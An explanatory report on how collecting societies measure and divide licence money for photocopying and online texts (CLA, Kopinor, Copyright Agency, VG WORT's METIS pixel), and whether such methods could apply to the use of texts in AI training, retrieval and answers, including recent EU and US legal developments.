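# Could collecting societies measure and pay for the use of texts in AI training?

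## What do collecting societies do, and what counts as use by an AI system?

A collecting society is an organisation that licenses rights for many authors and publishers together and pays them the proceeds. Lawyers also call it a collective management organisation. The first ones appeared in the nineteenth century, mostly in music, as Gervais and Finlay (2026) recount in *Collective Management*, a paper on the website of the American society CCC. Societies for text followed the photocopier. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, date the first photocopying licence to 1973, when the Swedish society Bonus Copyright Access came to terms with the country's education ministry. (Both authors work for the societies' international federation and favour licensing. The federation had over 160 members in about 90 countries when they wrote.)

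AI companies copy far more text than any school ever did, and many authors and publishers want to be paid for it. A collecting society that tried to arrange payment would have to settle how much the AI company pays and then, separately, how to divide the money. Photocopying shows that these two decisions can have little to do with each other.

### One licence fee, from a school to an author

Teachers in England copy book chapters and magazine articles for their classes. British copyright law has exceptions for some copying, but Huss-Ekerhult and Baris point out that an exception may not apply where a suitable licence is available. The government therefore buys a licence for schools, and buying centrally saves them money and paperwork, according to the Department for Education's *Copyright licences information for schools*. Its latest contract with the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), the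 British society for published text and images, appears in the official notice *Copyright Licences for Schools* (2026).

CLA can sell this licence only because rightsholders have given it permission, known as a mandate. It gets these mandates through the four societies that control it: the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) for writers, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) for publishers, and DACS and PICSEL for visual artists. Agreements with foreign societies add works from abroad. The works a society is entitled to license are its repertoire. CLA's repertoire contains more than 8 million print and online publications, according to its *Annual Transparency Report* (2025).

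The department buys a blanket licence, which covers every work in the repertoire for a single fee. Teachers can then copy without asking anyone, up to a limit. For schools, CLA sets that limit at one article, chapter, short story or poem, or 5% of the whole publication, whichever is greater.

In the year to March 2025, CLA invoiced £108.9 million, including £20.4 million for schools. It deducts 11% from renewed licences and 40% from new ones to cover its costs, and these deductions averaged 12.5%. The rest goes to the member societies, foreign societies and a separate body for newspapers. Across all its licences that year, CLA passed £47.8 million to PLS, £30.9 million to ALCS, £5.4 million to DACS and £1.0 million to PICSEL.

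ALCS divides the money among writers using a distribution rule, the formula by which a society shares out what it collects. Its published rule (ALCS, 2024) treats books and periodicals differently. Payments for books follow CLA's surveys, which record how many copies licensees made and of how many pages. For periodicals, the data show only which magazine or journal was copied, not which article. ALCS therefore asks writers to register their published articles and pays them from a fund for the periodical's subject. A writer whose article no school copied can be paid from the same fund as one whose article was copied in schools across the country.

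ALCS also deducts a commission of up to 11% and holds back payment until a British writer's balance reaches £10. When it receives money without data identifying the works, it splits the sum equally among eligible members. After three years, it does the same with money for a known work whose author it cannot identify.

If school money is divided in the same proportions as CLA's distributions as a whole, then of every £100 the department pays, CLA keeps about £12.50, publishers receive about £44 through PLS, and ALCS receives about £28.50, leaving about £25 for writers after commission. The real split for schools may differ. CLA's payments made up about two-thirds of the £45.2 million that ALCS (2025) collected that year.

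### The fee does not have to depend on the count

A blanket fee stays the same when a teacher copies one more page, and societies often set it by headcount. The school licence for copying recorded music costs 52 pence per pupil for 2026/27, according to CEFM's *PPL Digital Copying and Streaming Licence for Schools*, and nobody needs to know what the pupils listened to. CLA does ask selected schools what they copied, but only to share out the money. CLA (2021) told teachers who saw these surveys as a kind of policing that they are used to work out the owners' shares, "and that's all they're for". If the survey were badly wrong, the school would owe the same amount and authors would bear the loss.

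Counting uses is more contentious when the count affects the bill. In Australia, where schools copy under a licence imposed by law, the schools' Copyright Advisory Group complained that the monitoring system inflated the figures by recording several payable uses where there had once been one. This is one side's account, but it shows what both sides have at stake in the definition of "a use".

The legal form of a scheme determines whose works it covers and who can refuse. Gervais and Finlay distinguish several forms. A voluntary licence covers only the works of rightsholders who have authorised the society to license them. An extended collective licence begins the same way, but once the society represents a substantial number of rightsholders in a category, the law extends the licence to those who never joined, usually with a right to opt out. Under a statutory licence, the law lets the user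 copy without the rightsholder's consent, on condition of payment. A levy is a payment that the law sets on a product or its revenue, and many countries have one on blank discs or phones. The seller owes it whether or not anyone knows what people copied.

### Where an AI system uses a text

Photocopying a text is a single event, but a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, interacts with a text at several points and in quite different ways.

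A language model's developer first gathers a training corpus, the collection of texts from which the model learns, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software removes menus and duplicates and cuts the rest into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes as single units. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often many billions of them) to make the correct token slightly more likely. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. The finished model contains the accumulated effect of these adjustments rather than a file of the texts, although models can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in the corpus.

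Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of texts, such as questions with good answers. When someone asks the finished model a question, its parameters don't change, and it produces an answer one token at a time.

Many chatbots also search for texts when a user asks a question. Retrieval means fetching those texts, and engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation when the model then draws on them in its answer. Grounding means using a fetched text to support or check the answer, whether or not the reader sees the text or a link to it.

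| Point of use | What happens to the text | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Copying into a corpus | Software downloads and stores it | Files and download logs, if the developer keeps them |
| Training | It passes through the model once or several times and shifts the parameters | The developer can log which texts went in and how often, but not what the model took from each |
| Fine-tuning | The same, with a smaller selected set | A list of the set, usually far shorter |
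| Influence on an answer | Earlier shifts in the parameters affect the choice of tokens | None; researchers can only estimate it |
| Retrieval | The system fetches it and places it in the model's input | The system's log; sometimes also the publisher's server log |
| Display | The answer quotes, paraphrases or links to it | The answer itself, next to the user's question |

The row with no record is arguably the one authors care about most, since it is closest to the everyday idea that a machine "used my book" to write something. The AI company holds nearly all the other records. That alone need not prevent a collecting society from working, since collecting societies have always depended on what licensees tell them.

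Societies also have long practice in working with poor data. Australia's Copyright Agency, in *Data for distribution*, sorts its evidence into records of licences for single works, full records of each use under a blanket licence, surveys of a sample of licensees, and "indicative data", such as library holdings, which show only what was available to copy. Under this scheme, a complete retrieval log would count as a full record. A list of the training corpus would fall between a full record and indicative data, because it proves that the developer copied a text but shows only that the text was available for the model's later output.

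### Does an AI company owe anything?

A society can charge only for uses that need permission or for which the law requires payment. The courts have not settled which uses by AI systems those are.

In the European Union, the central rule is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. It allows automated analysis of works to which the user has lawful access. For commercial purposes, it applies only if the rightsholder has not opted out. Biga (2026) defends this rule as a workable compromise in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, but accepts that it needs standard, machine-readable opt-outs.

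The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice tests how far the exception goes. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, relying on the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the exception does, as a rule, permit training on protected works. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warns that some of his views on these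 hypothetical questions are provisional.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two remaining limits. Developers may not use plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries or bypass technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website may fetch, as a valid way of opting out. If the Court agrees with him, a developer that trains on lawfully accessible texts whose owners have not opted out will owe nothing under this exception. A society's training licence would then be worth most for works whose owners have opted out.

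Opting out may not lead to payment. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about the market in Szpunar's reasoning, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, and Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found that they can.

Szpunar leaves publishers more scope to claim infringement over retrieval. The press publishers' right protects an article's form of expression but not the facts in it. A chatbot's use of a retrieved article can infringe if the system accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A log of retrievals would therefore list far more uses than publishers could charge for under this test, because it would include every article from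 which the chatbot took only facts.

In Like Company's own example, someone asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the answer described a special pool, with its measurements, and the worries of critics, none of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the example probably did not infringe. A society that paid by counting which articles users ask about would still have credited the publisher.

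An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun to deliberate and will rule later. Two other Hungarian cases on generative AI are also pending, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

A second opinion from Szpunar, on 19 November 2026, concerns Belgian law, not AI, but it is relevant to what a legislature could do. Belgium gives authors and performers who have signed away their exclusive rights a claim to payment from streaming and content-sharing services, which they exercise through collecting societies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he sees no objection to this in principle, provided that rightsholders can still allow the use free of charge, though he finds some of the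 detailed rules contrary to EU law. He also thinks that a state may require online services to give press publishers the information needed to calculate a payment, provided that the requirement goes no further than necessary and the publishers keep the information confidential. A similar duty on AI companies would give publishers some of the records in the table above.

In American law, whether a company may train AI on copyrighted texts without permission depends on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge found training on lawfully bought books highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge thought that training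 without permission would often be unlawful, but decided for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of market harm. Gervais and Finlay expect conflicting rulings around the world for the foreseeable future. They add that the reach of fair use affects what a licence is worth, since part of what the buyer gets is freedom from doubt about whether the use is lawful.

### Five tests for a way of measuring

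If an AI company pays because of a court ruling, a statute or its own caution, the society still has to divide the money. Five questions apply to any method it might use.

Each author's share has to be accurate. A survey can get a large publisher's share about right and still give a nearly random result for a poet whose work two schools copied. ALCS does not try to achieve this accuracy in its article scheme, because the data are not good enough.

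A related worry is that samples can miss little-used works. PwC's *An economic analysis of education exceptions in copyright*, with figures from around 2010, found that nearly 43,000 authors received money from CLA's education licences. About 4% of them, 1,700 authors, received 65% of what ALCS paid to British book authors from those licences. Any sample will find those 1,700, but the others are harder to find, and a training corpus drawn from the web includes vastly more authors like them.

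The method also has to resist manipulation. Once payments depend on a count, someone will try to inflate it, and generating a thousand near-identical web pages, or having a program request them, is far easier than persuading a thousand teachers to photocopy a chapter.

Collecting societies deduct their costs from authors' money. Two sets of deductions already take more than a fifth of a writer's share of the school fee, and ALCS limits its search for missing authors because tracing one can cost more than the sum due. Payments for AI use could be even smaller because they would be spread over many more texts.

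The last test is privacy. A chatbot's log may reveal that a particular person asked about a tumour or a divorce, which is more sensitive than a survey's record that a school photocopied some pages about rivers. Gervais and Finlay suggest that collective licensing may help to protect users' privacy where uses are hard to control, and a blanket fee does spare users from accounting for each use. A society that measured each answer precisely could easily lose that advantage.

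## How do societies measure photocopying and digital copying?

Once a school has paid its blanket fee, the society needs evidence of what the teachers copied. The most direct evidence is a record of every copy. WIPO's *Collective Management of Text and Image-Based Works* (2023), a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, calls this full reporting and describes it as ideal, although it can create a lot of paperwork for licensees and societies. Most societies instead survey a sample of licensees or pay for works that licensees could have copied, and many do both.

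### Recording every copy

The American society CCC sells a licence under which the customer records every copy it makes. According to WIPO, CCC then charges for each copy at a rate chosen by the rightsholder and passes on the money, minus a service fee. The same record is used to calculate the customer's bill and to divide the money among rightsholders. This method is more practical for a company that copies single articles than for a teacher who needs to copy thirty worksheets before a lesson.

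Software makes full records easier to keep. All New Zealand universities extract copying data from specialised software and regularly send it to their society, according to Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Knowing what is copied*.

In *Royalties Data Collection*, CLA tells British universities to record the digital copies they make in each academic year, while it continues to survey photocopying. At the University of Bath, the library separately reports the extracts it scans for course pages, and staff report photocopies only during a survey. An author whose chapter the library scans should therefore appear in CLA's data, but gets no credit for a photocopy that a lecturer makes of the same chapter in a month without a survey.

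### Asking a sample

Surveys vary in length and in how much work they involve. The Irish Copyright Licensing Agency's *Data collection in schools* describes a survey of five teaching days in which teachers copy the page with the book's barcode and fill in a label. The University of Warwick once ran a six-week survey for CLA. Staff copied the title page, attached a label with the quantities and put the page in a collection box.

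More recent British surveys use online forms. Staff at the University of St Andrews, but not students, had to complete one each time they copied, scanned or printed copyright material between 19 January and 6 March 2026, according to the university's notice *Copyright Licencing Agency*. The University of York added a button to campus printers for a survey from September to November, as described in its *CLA data collection exercise* (2024). Derby City Council's *The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) Collection of Royalties Data* announced a survey of schools in the summer term of 2025 that covered scanning and digital re-use as well as photocopying.

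Denmark's society, Copydan Writing, asks selected institutions to report their copying for a period ranging from a semester to a full year. Australia's Copyright Agency surveys digital use at each selected university for 12 weeks and staggers the surveys so that together they cover the whole year. According to WIPO, each university takes part about once every three to five years.

To pay for a particular title, the society has to match each record to a publication. The barcode page helps because it carries the ISBN, a number that identifies one edition of a book. Periodicals have a similar number, the ISSN, but it identifies the journal and not the article, which is one reason ALCS has to ask writers to register their articles. The society also has to clean the data. CLA's *Royalties Data Collection* page tells central government offices to include anything they are unsure about, because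 CLA staff will filter out what they cannot use.

The society then scales up the results. *More About Reprographic Rights Organizations*, an undated guide from the American illustrators' group ASIP, puts the Danish sample at 5% of schools, so each copy in it stands for about 20 nationwide. Societies adjust the weight of each copy for the institution's size, so that a small college's records count for less than a large university's.

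Scaled-up counts can also determine the fee. In education, according to WIPO's guide, the usual method is to estimate the total number of protected pages copied in a year, divide it by the number of students, and multiply the result by a price per page. The guide says universities typically copy 300 to 400 pages per student per year. At an invented price of 2 cents a page, 350 pages would cost $7 per student.

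The fee depends on the total amount of copying, but dividing it correctly among authors requires knowing the mix of works copied. If every lecturer overstates all copying by 10%, the university pays 10% too much, but each author's share of the fee stays the same. If lecturers forget to report poems, the fee hardly changes, but poets lose money.

### A Norwegian survey from start to finish

Kopinor's *Kopiering i Norge 2024* (2025) describes one survey in detail. The polling company Ipsos conducts it, and Kopinor, the Norwegian society for text and images, uses the results to divide the money it collects from public administration and business.

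Ipsos chose people aged 15 or over from its panels and population databases, in proportion to the population by sex, age and region. It interviewed 10,670 working people about copying at work from January to December 2024. It then removed 537 schoolteachers because Kopinor surveys them separately, which left 10,133 people.

Spreading the work over a year deals with an old objection to short surveys. In 1977 Norway's education ministry surveyed 485 schools for two weeks. Statistisk sentralbyrå (1982), the national statistics office, reports that the main objection was that such a short period made the estimate for the whole year uncertain.

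The Ipsos questionnaire distinguishes photocopying, scanning, printing and purely digital copying, such as saving a file from the internet. Respondents say when they last copied something, what kind of material it was, how many pages it had, and how many copies they made or how many people they shared it with. The categories of material are broad, such as textbooks and other non-fiction, fiction, newspapers and sheet music. The published results use these categories and give no figures for individual titles.

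Ipsos estimates a year's copying from one remembered copy by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how recent the copy was. Someone who copied yesterday is assumed to copy much more in a year than someone who last copied months ago. Ipsos also asks how often people usually copy, but doesn't use the answers in its estimates because they are too high. In the 2016 data, 22% of respondents said they usually copied every day, but only 13% had copied the day before. If people exaggerate every kind of copying equally, the exaggeration affects a fee based on page counts much more than it affects how the money is divided.

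The volume of a copying act is the number of pages multiplied by the number of copies, and this multiplication can make survey results unstable. Ipsos gives the example of people who copy between 1 and 10 pages and make between 1 and 10 copies. The volume can reach 100 pages, but 81 of the 100 possible combinations come to 50 or fewer. Real data are far more skewed, with many small volumes and a few enormous ones. By chance, one year's survey may include twice as many of these enormous volumes as the next.

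Analysts used to remove outliers by judgement, which was slow and gave them an influence over the results that they did not want. Since 2019 Ipsos has used a method by Jan Otto Malmberg, whose earlier work was for the Finnish society Kopiosto. It ranks all the volumes and adjusts them towards a lognormal curve, a standard shape for data with a long tail of large values. This makes the results steadier, but works that people really do copy in bulk may lose some of their share.

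Finally, Ipsos adjusts the balance between public and private employers to match the organisations that hold Kopinor licences. Even after these adjustments, results from a single year are unreliable. In 2024 songbooks made up 18% of the photocopied volume, against 5% for 2020–2024. If volumes were similar each year, songbooks averaged about 2% in the other four. Sheet music accounted for 27% of scanning in 2024 and 12% over the five years. A few heavy copiers in the sample seem a likelier explanation than a real change in what offices copy. Kopinor therefore bases its payments on five years of results, which for 2020–2024 meant 43,402 interviews.

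Kopinor pays the money to its 23 member organisations, not directly to authors. According to *Fordeling av kollektivt vederlag* (Levin, Smith-Meyer and Wøllo, 2024), Kopinor estimates the mix of prose, photographs and drawings in photocopied books by studying what published books contain in general. A photographers' organisation can therefore receive money for textbook copying even if people mostly copied pages without pictures. Because its payments come without detailed data, Kopinor tells the organisations that they may use knowledge from other fields when they pay individuals.

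### What surveys cost

Until 2010 Kopinor used a more thorough method, in which selected workplaces made an extra paper copy of everything they copied, normally for four weeks, and a statistical agency sorted the extra copies by content and origin. According to Levin and colleagues, questionnaires replaced this method because it could capture only paper copying and because licensees had become harder to persuade to take part. In the 2024 survey, scanning and digital copying made up 65% of the volume copied at work, so a survey of paper copies would now miss most of the copying.

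The older surveys took a lot of labour. *Undersøkelse om kopiering på universiteter og høgskoler* (Sundvoll and Solheim, 1996) describes a pilot study for Norwegian universities that needed staff from two sections of the national statistics office. *Kopiering ved universiteter og høgskoler* (Roll-Hansen, Solheim and Zhang, 1998) reports the full survey, which took seven rounds of data collection. A steering group from the universities, Kopinor and the ministry met after each round.

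Societies' accounts tend not to separate the cost of measuring copying from general administration. Copyright Agency deducted 14.9%, or A$8.0 million, from Australian schools' fees for 2026, but this covers all its administration, and regular school surveys had stopped six years earlier. The accounts also leave out the time teachers and lecturers spend filling in the forms. Copyright Agency's *How do you calculate payments* promises members the best data available "at a reasonable cost", which is a sensible limit because members' money covers that cost.

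### What chance does to a small author

Suppose a survey records *n* copies and one work accounts for a share *p* of all copying. On average, the survey will record *np* copies of that work. The actual count will typically differ from this average by about √(*np*) by chance, so the relative error is about 1/√(*np*). The probability of missing the work altogether is about e^(−*np*), where e is roughly 2.718.

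For a survey with 100,000 recorded copies, dividing £1 million, this gives:

| True share of copying | Correct payment | Expected records | Typical error | Chance of no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £10,000 | 1,000 | 3% | Practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 | 100 | 10% | Practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £1 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |

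An author who should receive £10 has a 37% chance of getting nothing, a 37% chance of getting the correct £10, an 18% chance of getting £20, and an 8% chance of getting £30 or more. Over many years the payments will average £10, but an author whose book is in use for only a few years may never receive that average.

Copyright Agency's *Why have only some of my works received a payment* explains to members that payments from schools and universities are based mostly on a sample.

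Real surveys are less accurate than the table shows because people make copies in batches. A teacher who hands out 30 copies of a poem has made one decision. If every record in the survey belonged to a class set of 30, the 100,000 copies would represent about 3,300 independent choices. The typical error for a work with a 1% share would rise from 3% to 17%. The survey would miss a work with a share of 1 in 100,000 about 97% of the time, and when it did record the work, the society would pay 30 times the correct amount. Copyright Agency's weights for survey data take account of how many schools copied a title as well as how many copies they made, which should reduce this effect.

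The formula also accounts only for errors due to chance. A bigger sample does not help if some people never answer or always leave out the same things. CLA told government offices that it expected only some of them to provide figures, since many had closed their libraries. Copying by students at St Andrews is missing from the survey however many lecturers reply. In Ireland, a leaflet for schools urges teachers to take part because up to 95% of the authors who receive money from the licence are fellow teachers. This gives teachers a good reason to fill in the form carefully, but it also gives some of them a personal interest in the result.

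Larger surveys soon become uneconomic, because halving the error takes four times as many records. To estimate the £10 author's payment to within 10%, the survey would need 10 million records instead of 100,000, and no society would spend that much to correct a £10 payment.

Pooling several years of surveys is cheaper. Five surveys of 100,000 records each would cut the chance of missing this author to below 1%, although the typical error would still be 45%. Pooling also relies on older data, so an author whose first book came out last year would have only one year of copying in a five-year pool. *Reprographic Royalties*, a critique written on behalf of visual artists, similarly warns that when surveys are infrequent, artists who start work after the latest one may get nothing.

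A society can also measure the large shares and divide the rest equally, as Kopinor does with the money that schools, public administration and business pay for foreign works. A country with more than 1% of this money receives its measured share. The other countries split the remainder equally, with none getting more than 1%. The United States had 45.7% of the foreign copies in the 2024 workplace survey, so its payment is based on good evidence. For a country with only a few records, an equal share is probably no worse than a measured one. Kopinor's *Retningslinjer for forvaltning og fordeling av vederlag* (2026) also lets the board use methods other than statistics to set the split between Norwegian and foreign works.

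### Paying without a record of copying

Some societies pay rightsholders according to which works are on the market, instead of asking users what they copied. *IFRRO publishes study on Reproduction Rights Organizations (RROs) in European countries*, a summary by the European Federation of Journalists, says that rightsholders in some countries chose this method. WIPO calls it objective availability. The reasoning is that people can copy anything on sale and will probably copy most of it at some point. Rightsholders report their publications, and the society may give some kinds more weight, for instance because surveys show that people copy non-fiction more than fiction. Societies often use this method for private copying, which is very hard to observe.

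Australian schools now show what happens when a survey stops. Copyright Agency's *Annual Licence Fees from Schools* (2026) explains how it will divide the A$54 million that it invoiced them for the year. Schools have not taken part in regular surveys since March 2020, when the pandemic began. Copyright Agency still uses the survey records from 2019 to that month, and adds titles from:

- questionnaires that teachers completed between 2021 and 2025
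- a pilot study in seven schools
- lists of recent textbooks from the sales database Nielsen BookScan
- the 1,000 most borrowed titles from a lending scheme for educational libraries
- a catalogue used by school libraries, and the publishers' own database

Nearly all these added titles receive a "median weight", the middle value that titles had in past surveys. Copyright Agency adjusts this weight when several schools or teachers report the same title. A textbook on the BookScan list gets the same starting weight whether it sold 50 copies or 50,000, because Copyright Agency uses the sales data only to identify which books exist. In effect, most of these payments are for a title being available, at a rate taken from past surveys.

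The survey evidence is also shrinking. Copyright Agency (2023) used school records going back to 2016 for that year's distribution, but the records used for the 2026 distribution start in 2019. A book published after March 2020 cannot appear in the survey records, so its author depends entirely on the other lists.

Paying strictly in proportion to sales would use more of the information. WIPO mentions that publishers can divide money according to their market shares. But sales can be a poor guide to copying, because one sometimes replaces the other. A school that owns a full set of a textbook has little reason to copy it, while a teacher with the only copy of an out-of-print anthology may copy it every year. Many licences forbid any copying of exercise books, so a sales-based formula could reward works that nobody was allowed to copy.

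Library loans are also an imperfect measure of copying. Under public lending right, governments pay authors for the free loan of their books, and 35 countries had such a system in September 2021. Some systems count loans, and others count the copies on library shelves. WIPO's guide suggests that a society without copying data for fiction could use the loan figures for novels, a method it calls analogy. Loans are better evidence of copying than the mere existence of a book, because they show that people wanted to read it, but people may rarely photocopy a much-borrowed thriller.

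Counting a library's stock makes more sense when the licence covers that stock. Norway's National Library puts books online under an agreement with Kopinor. Levin and colleagues list two sample surveys of that collection, in 2014 and 2018, which determined the mix of books and content. Kopinor pays for access, so a list of what the library offers directly describes the licensed use.

### Disputes over the results

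The Australian survey ended amid a dispute as well as the pandemic. In 2017 Copyright Agency and the schools' Copyright Advisory Group agreed to work on new ways to collect data that would take less of teachers' time. Either side could ask the Copyright Tribunal for help if they had no solution by September 2020. Copyright Agency did so in May 2021, and in May 2026 both sides were still working with the Tribunal on a replacement.

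The schools kept paying throughout. Under a 2022 agreement, they pay a flat A$13 per student per year, which requires no count of copies. *Copyright survey*, an undated page from the Queensland Department of Education, describes a system in which selected schools had to take part in sampling that helped to determine both the fee and how it was divided. Once the parties had set the fee by other means, losing the survey did not reduce Copyright Agency's income, but it left the society with poorer evidence for dividing the money.

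Norway has tried to prevent bargaining over the statistics. Under Kopinor's *Prosedyrer for fordeling av kollektivt vederlag* (2026), member organisations may not contest statistics once the board has approved them. The board can also reject a survey. Levin and colleagues list a 2002 survey of government offices as rejected, and Kopinor never used a university survey from 2004/05 or a municipal one from 2010.

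The organisations still negotiate how much each of them should receive for each category. Authors' and publishers' organisations first agree how to split the money between the two sides, and each side then divides its part. If they cannot agree, a committee decides, and a party can appeal to arbitration. In 1985 the arbitrators ruled on two questions that even a perfect record of every copy would not have settled. They held that the publishers' share should depend mainly on the sales they had lost, or could be expected to lose, to copying. They also accepted that Norway's association of literary authors could not claim money for non-fiction merely because some of its members also wrote it.

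Authors have less say when their society pays by category. *Reprographic Royalties* calls such payments potentially very inaccurate, with too much going to one party and too little to others. It also prints a reply from Marianne Shock, administrator of the Authors Coalition, which distributes foreign societies' money in the United States. Shock says the Coalition's agreements require it to follow the foreign society's method and spend such money for the collective benefit of the right class of authors. If a Norwegian survey did not identify an American illustrator's drawings, no one in America can reconstruct the missing record.

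### Good for groups, poor for individuals

A survey can accurately estimate how much a group of works is copied but be nearly useless for estimating how much each work is copied. If 10,000 works each account for 1 in 100,000 copies, together they make up 10% of all copying. A survey with 100,000 independent records would find about 10,000 copies of them, enough to measure their combined share to within about 1% of its true value. But it would find no copies of about 3,700 of the works.

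Kopinor pays organisations, so it needs estimates only for groups, which a large survey can supply. CLA and Copydan Writing want payments to reach particular titles, and their surveys can do this for popular textbooks. For a rarely copied work, the payment depends largely on whether the survey happens to record a copy, though it is fair on average. Whether an equal share would be better is partly a matter of taste. It would remove the role of chance, but it would also move money from authors whose works were copied to authors whose works were not.

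If an AI system drew evenly on 10 million web pages, a sample of 100,000 uses could credit at most 1% of them. Sampling AI conversations would have this limit. A counting pixel avoids sampling by reporting every view of the web page that carries it, but it counts human readers, not uses by AI. A society could still use a sample to learn how much of the money should go to news, fiction or science, but it would need another rule for paying individual authors.

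## What does a counting pixel measure?

German law allows people to copy texts for private use, including texts on the internet, and a levy on printers, computers, phones and other devices pays for this. VG WORT, the German collecting society for texts, received €60.5 million from the levy for written works in 2025, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. To divide the part meant for online texts, VG WORT runs METIS, which counts views of individual web pages.

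A counting pixel measures views of a text, which VG WORT uses in METIS to estimate the text's "probability of copying". According to VG WORT's *Integrationsbeschreibung METIS für Verlage* (2025), a manual for publishers, the society cannot detect copying and therefore assumes that people often copy what they often read. A text with strict copy protection earns nothing however many people read it, because they cannot copy it.

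### From a page view to a payment

Each text gets its own mark, with a public code and a private code. The publisher puts the public code in the address of a transparent one-pixel image on the page and stores the private code with the article. A reader's browser downloads the text and then separately requests the image from a counting server. The request contains the public code, so the server can add a view to the right text. The company Kantar does the counting for VG WORT with a system that the German advertising industry also uses.

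METIS is meant to count a reader once, even if that person reloads the page. A session cookie, a small temporary file in the browser, lets the server recognise repeat views within one session. VG WORT (2013) reported that Bavaria's data protection authority had no objection to the system. VG WORT's *Verteilungsplan* (2025) limits the count to views from Germany and excludes any that the author or publisher caused, directly or indirectly.

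Some of the filtering depends on how the publisher builds the page. Browsers normally report which page contains the image. If a site's settings shorten that address to the home page, the views seem to come from a page without the article, and VG WORT may discard them. Some sites automatically load a second article below the first. A reader who did not choose the second article is unlikely to copy it, so the publisher has to wait to load its mark until the reader scrolls down to it.

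VG WORT pays for a text only if the author or publisher reports it, giving its private code, title, web address and full wording, and naming everyone who wrote or translated it. VG WORT compares the reported wording with the page online before paying. The text must also have at least 1,800 characters, roughly a page, and have reached a minimum number of views, which the board sets at the end of each year. The minimum was 1,500 in May 2025, according to VG WORT's *Information zur geplanten METIS Reform* (2025).

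A text that reaches the minimum earns a flat sum, split into an author's share and a publisher's share. VG WORT's *Ausschüttung im September 2026 für 2025* (2026) gives the basic amount as €17.93 per text for 2025, down from €19.73 the year before. This amount falls when more texts qualify or when there is less money to divide. Levy income for text fell from €72.8 million in 2023 (VG WORT, *Geschäftsbericht 2024*) to €65.4 million in 2024 and €60.5 million in 2025.

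### Checking views against real copying

VG WORT's 2023 empirical study of how people copy from the internet found that METIS paid too little for certain kinds of text and forms of publication that people did copy. VG WORT did not specify which ones in its four-page summary for members, but the remedies suggest long texts, e-books and journal articles.

The members approved a reform on 24 May 2025 after what VG WORT (2025) called intensive discussions. It applies to payments from 2027. At least 80% of the money for online texts will still follow counted views. Up to 20% will go to works without marks that have a proven distribution, which is a version of the "objective availability" method that some societies use for photocopying. VG WORT's *METIS für Urheber* (2026) lists the kinds of proof it accepts:

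- for an e-book, 50 sales in a calendar year or enough copies in library catalogues
- for an article in an online journal, at least two German libraries that offer the journal
- for other texts, publication on the website of an eligible broadcaster, or on an audited site with at least a million visits a year

VG WORT can pay for a work's views every year, but for its distribution only once. If distribution would pay more per work than views, VG WORT will combine the money for both and pay a single rate. The rate for works that were merely available therefore can't exceed the rate for works with counted readers, though an e-book with three or more authors earns two to five times that rate, depending on the number of authors.

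VG WORT justifies the 80/20 split by arguing that view counts are "particularly valid" evidence because they relate to use, whereas distribution rests on blanket assumptions. This argument has some merit, but inferring copying from reading also requires an assumption, and the 2023 study had just criticized the results of that inference.

The reform also lowers the minimum for some long texts to a quarter of the usual number, or 375 views if the minimum stays at 1,500. Under the adopted rules, a work must have more than 10,000 characters and either carry an ISBN or a DOI (a permanent identifier used mainly for academic work) or appear in a publication with an ISSN. VG WORT's summary gives only the length requirement, as 10,000 characters or more. A 12,000-character essay on a personal blog without any of these identifiers still needs 1,500 views.

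No author may receive more than 0.1% of the money for authors in a year, and no publisher more than 10% of the money for publishers. Anything above these caps goes into the next year's payments. VG WORT will evaluate the reform after the 2028 payout and report to its members in 2029.

Short poems used to be exempt from the minimum length, but they lost the exemption for views counted from 2026. VG WORT's *Verteilungsplan* (2026) restores the exemption for payments from 2028, for up to 50 poems a year per author or publisher.

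### Three texts, one just below the line

The table applies the new rules to three invented texts, using the 1,500 minimum and the latest basic amount. All three are free to read.

| Text | Length in characters | Views in a year | Payment | Payment per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news report | 4,000 | 1,490 | €0 | 0 |
| National news report | 5,000 | 30,000 | €21.52 | 0.07 cents |
| Article in a journal with an ISSN | 25,000 | 400 | €17.93 | 4.5 cents |

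Ten more readers would have earned the local report €17.93. The national report gets the basic amount plus 20%, because it has more than 15 times the minimum number of views. The bonus rises to a maximum of 40% at 150 times the minimum, or 225,000 views. Each view of the journal article brings in over 60 times as much as a view of the national report.

Paywalls matter too. VG WORT multiplies views behind a paywall by three, so the local report would have qualified with 500 paying readers.

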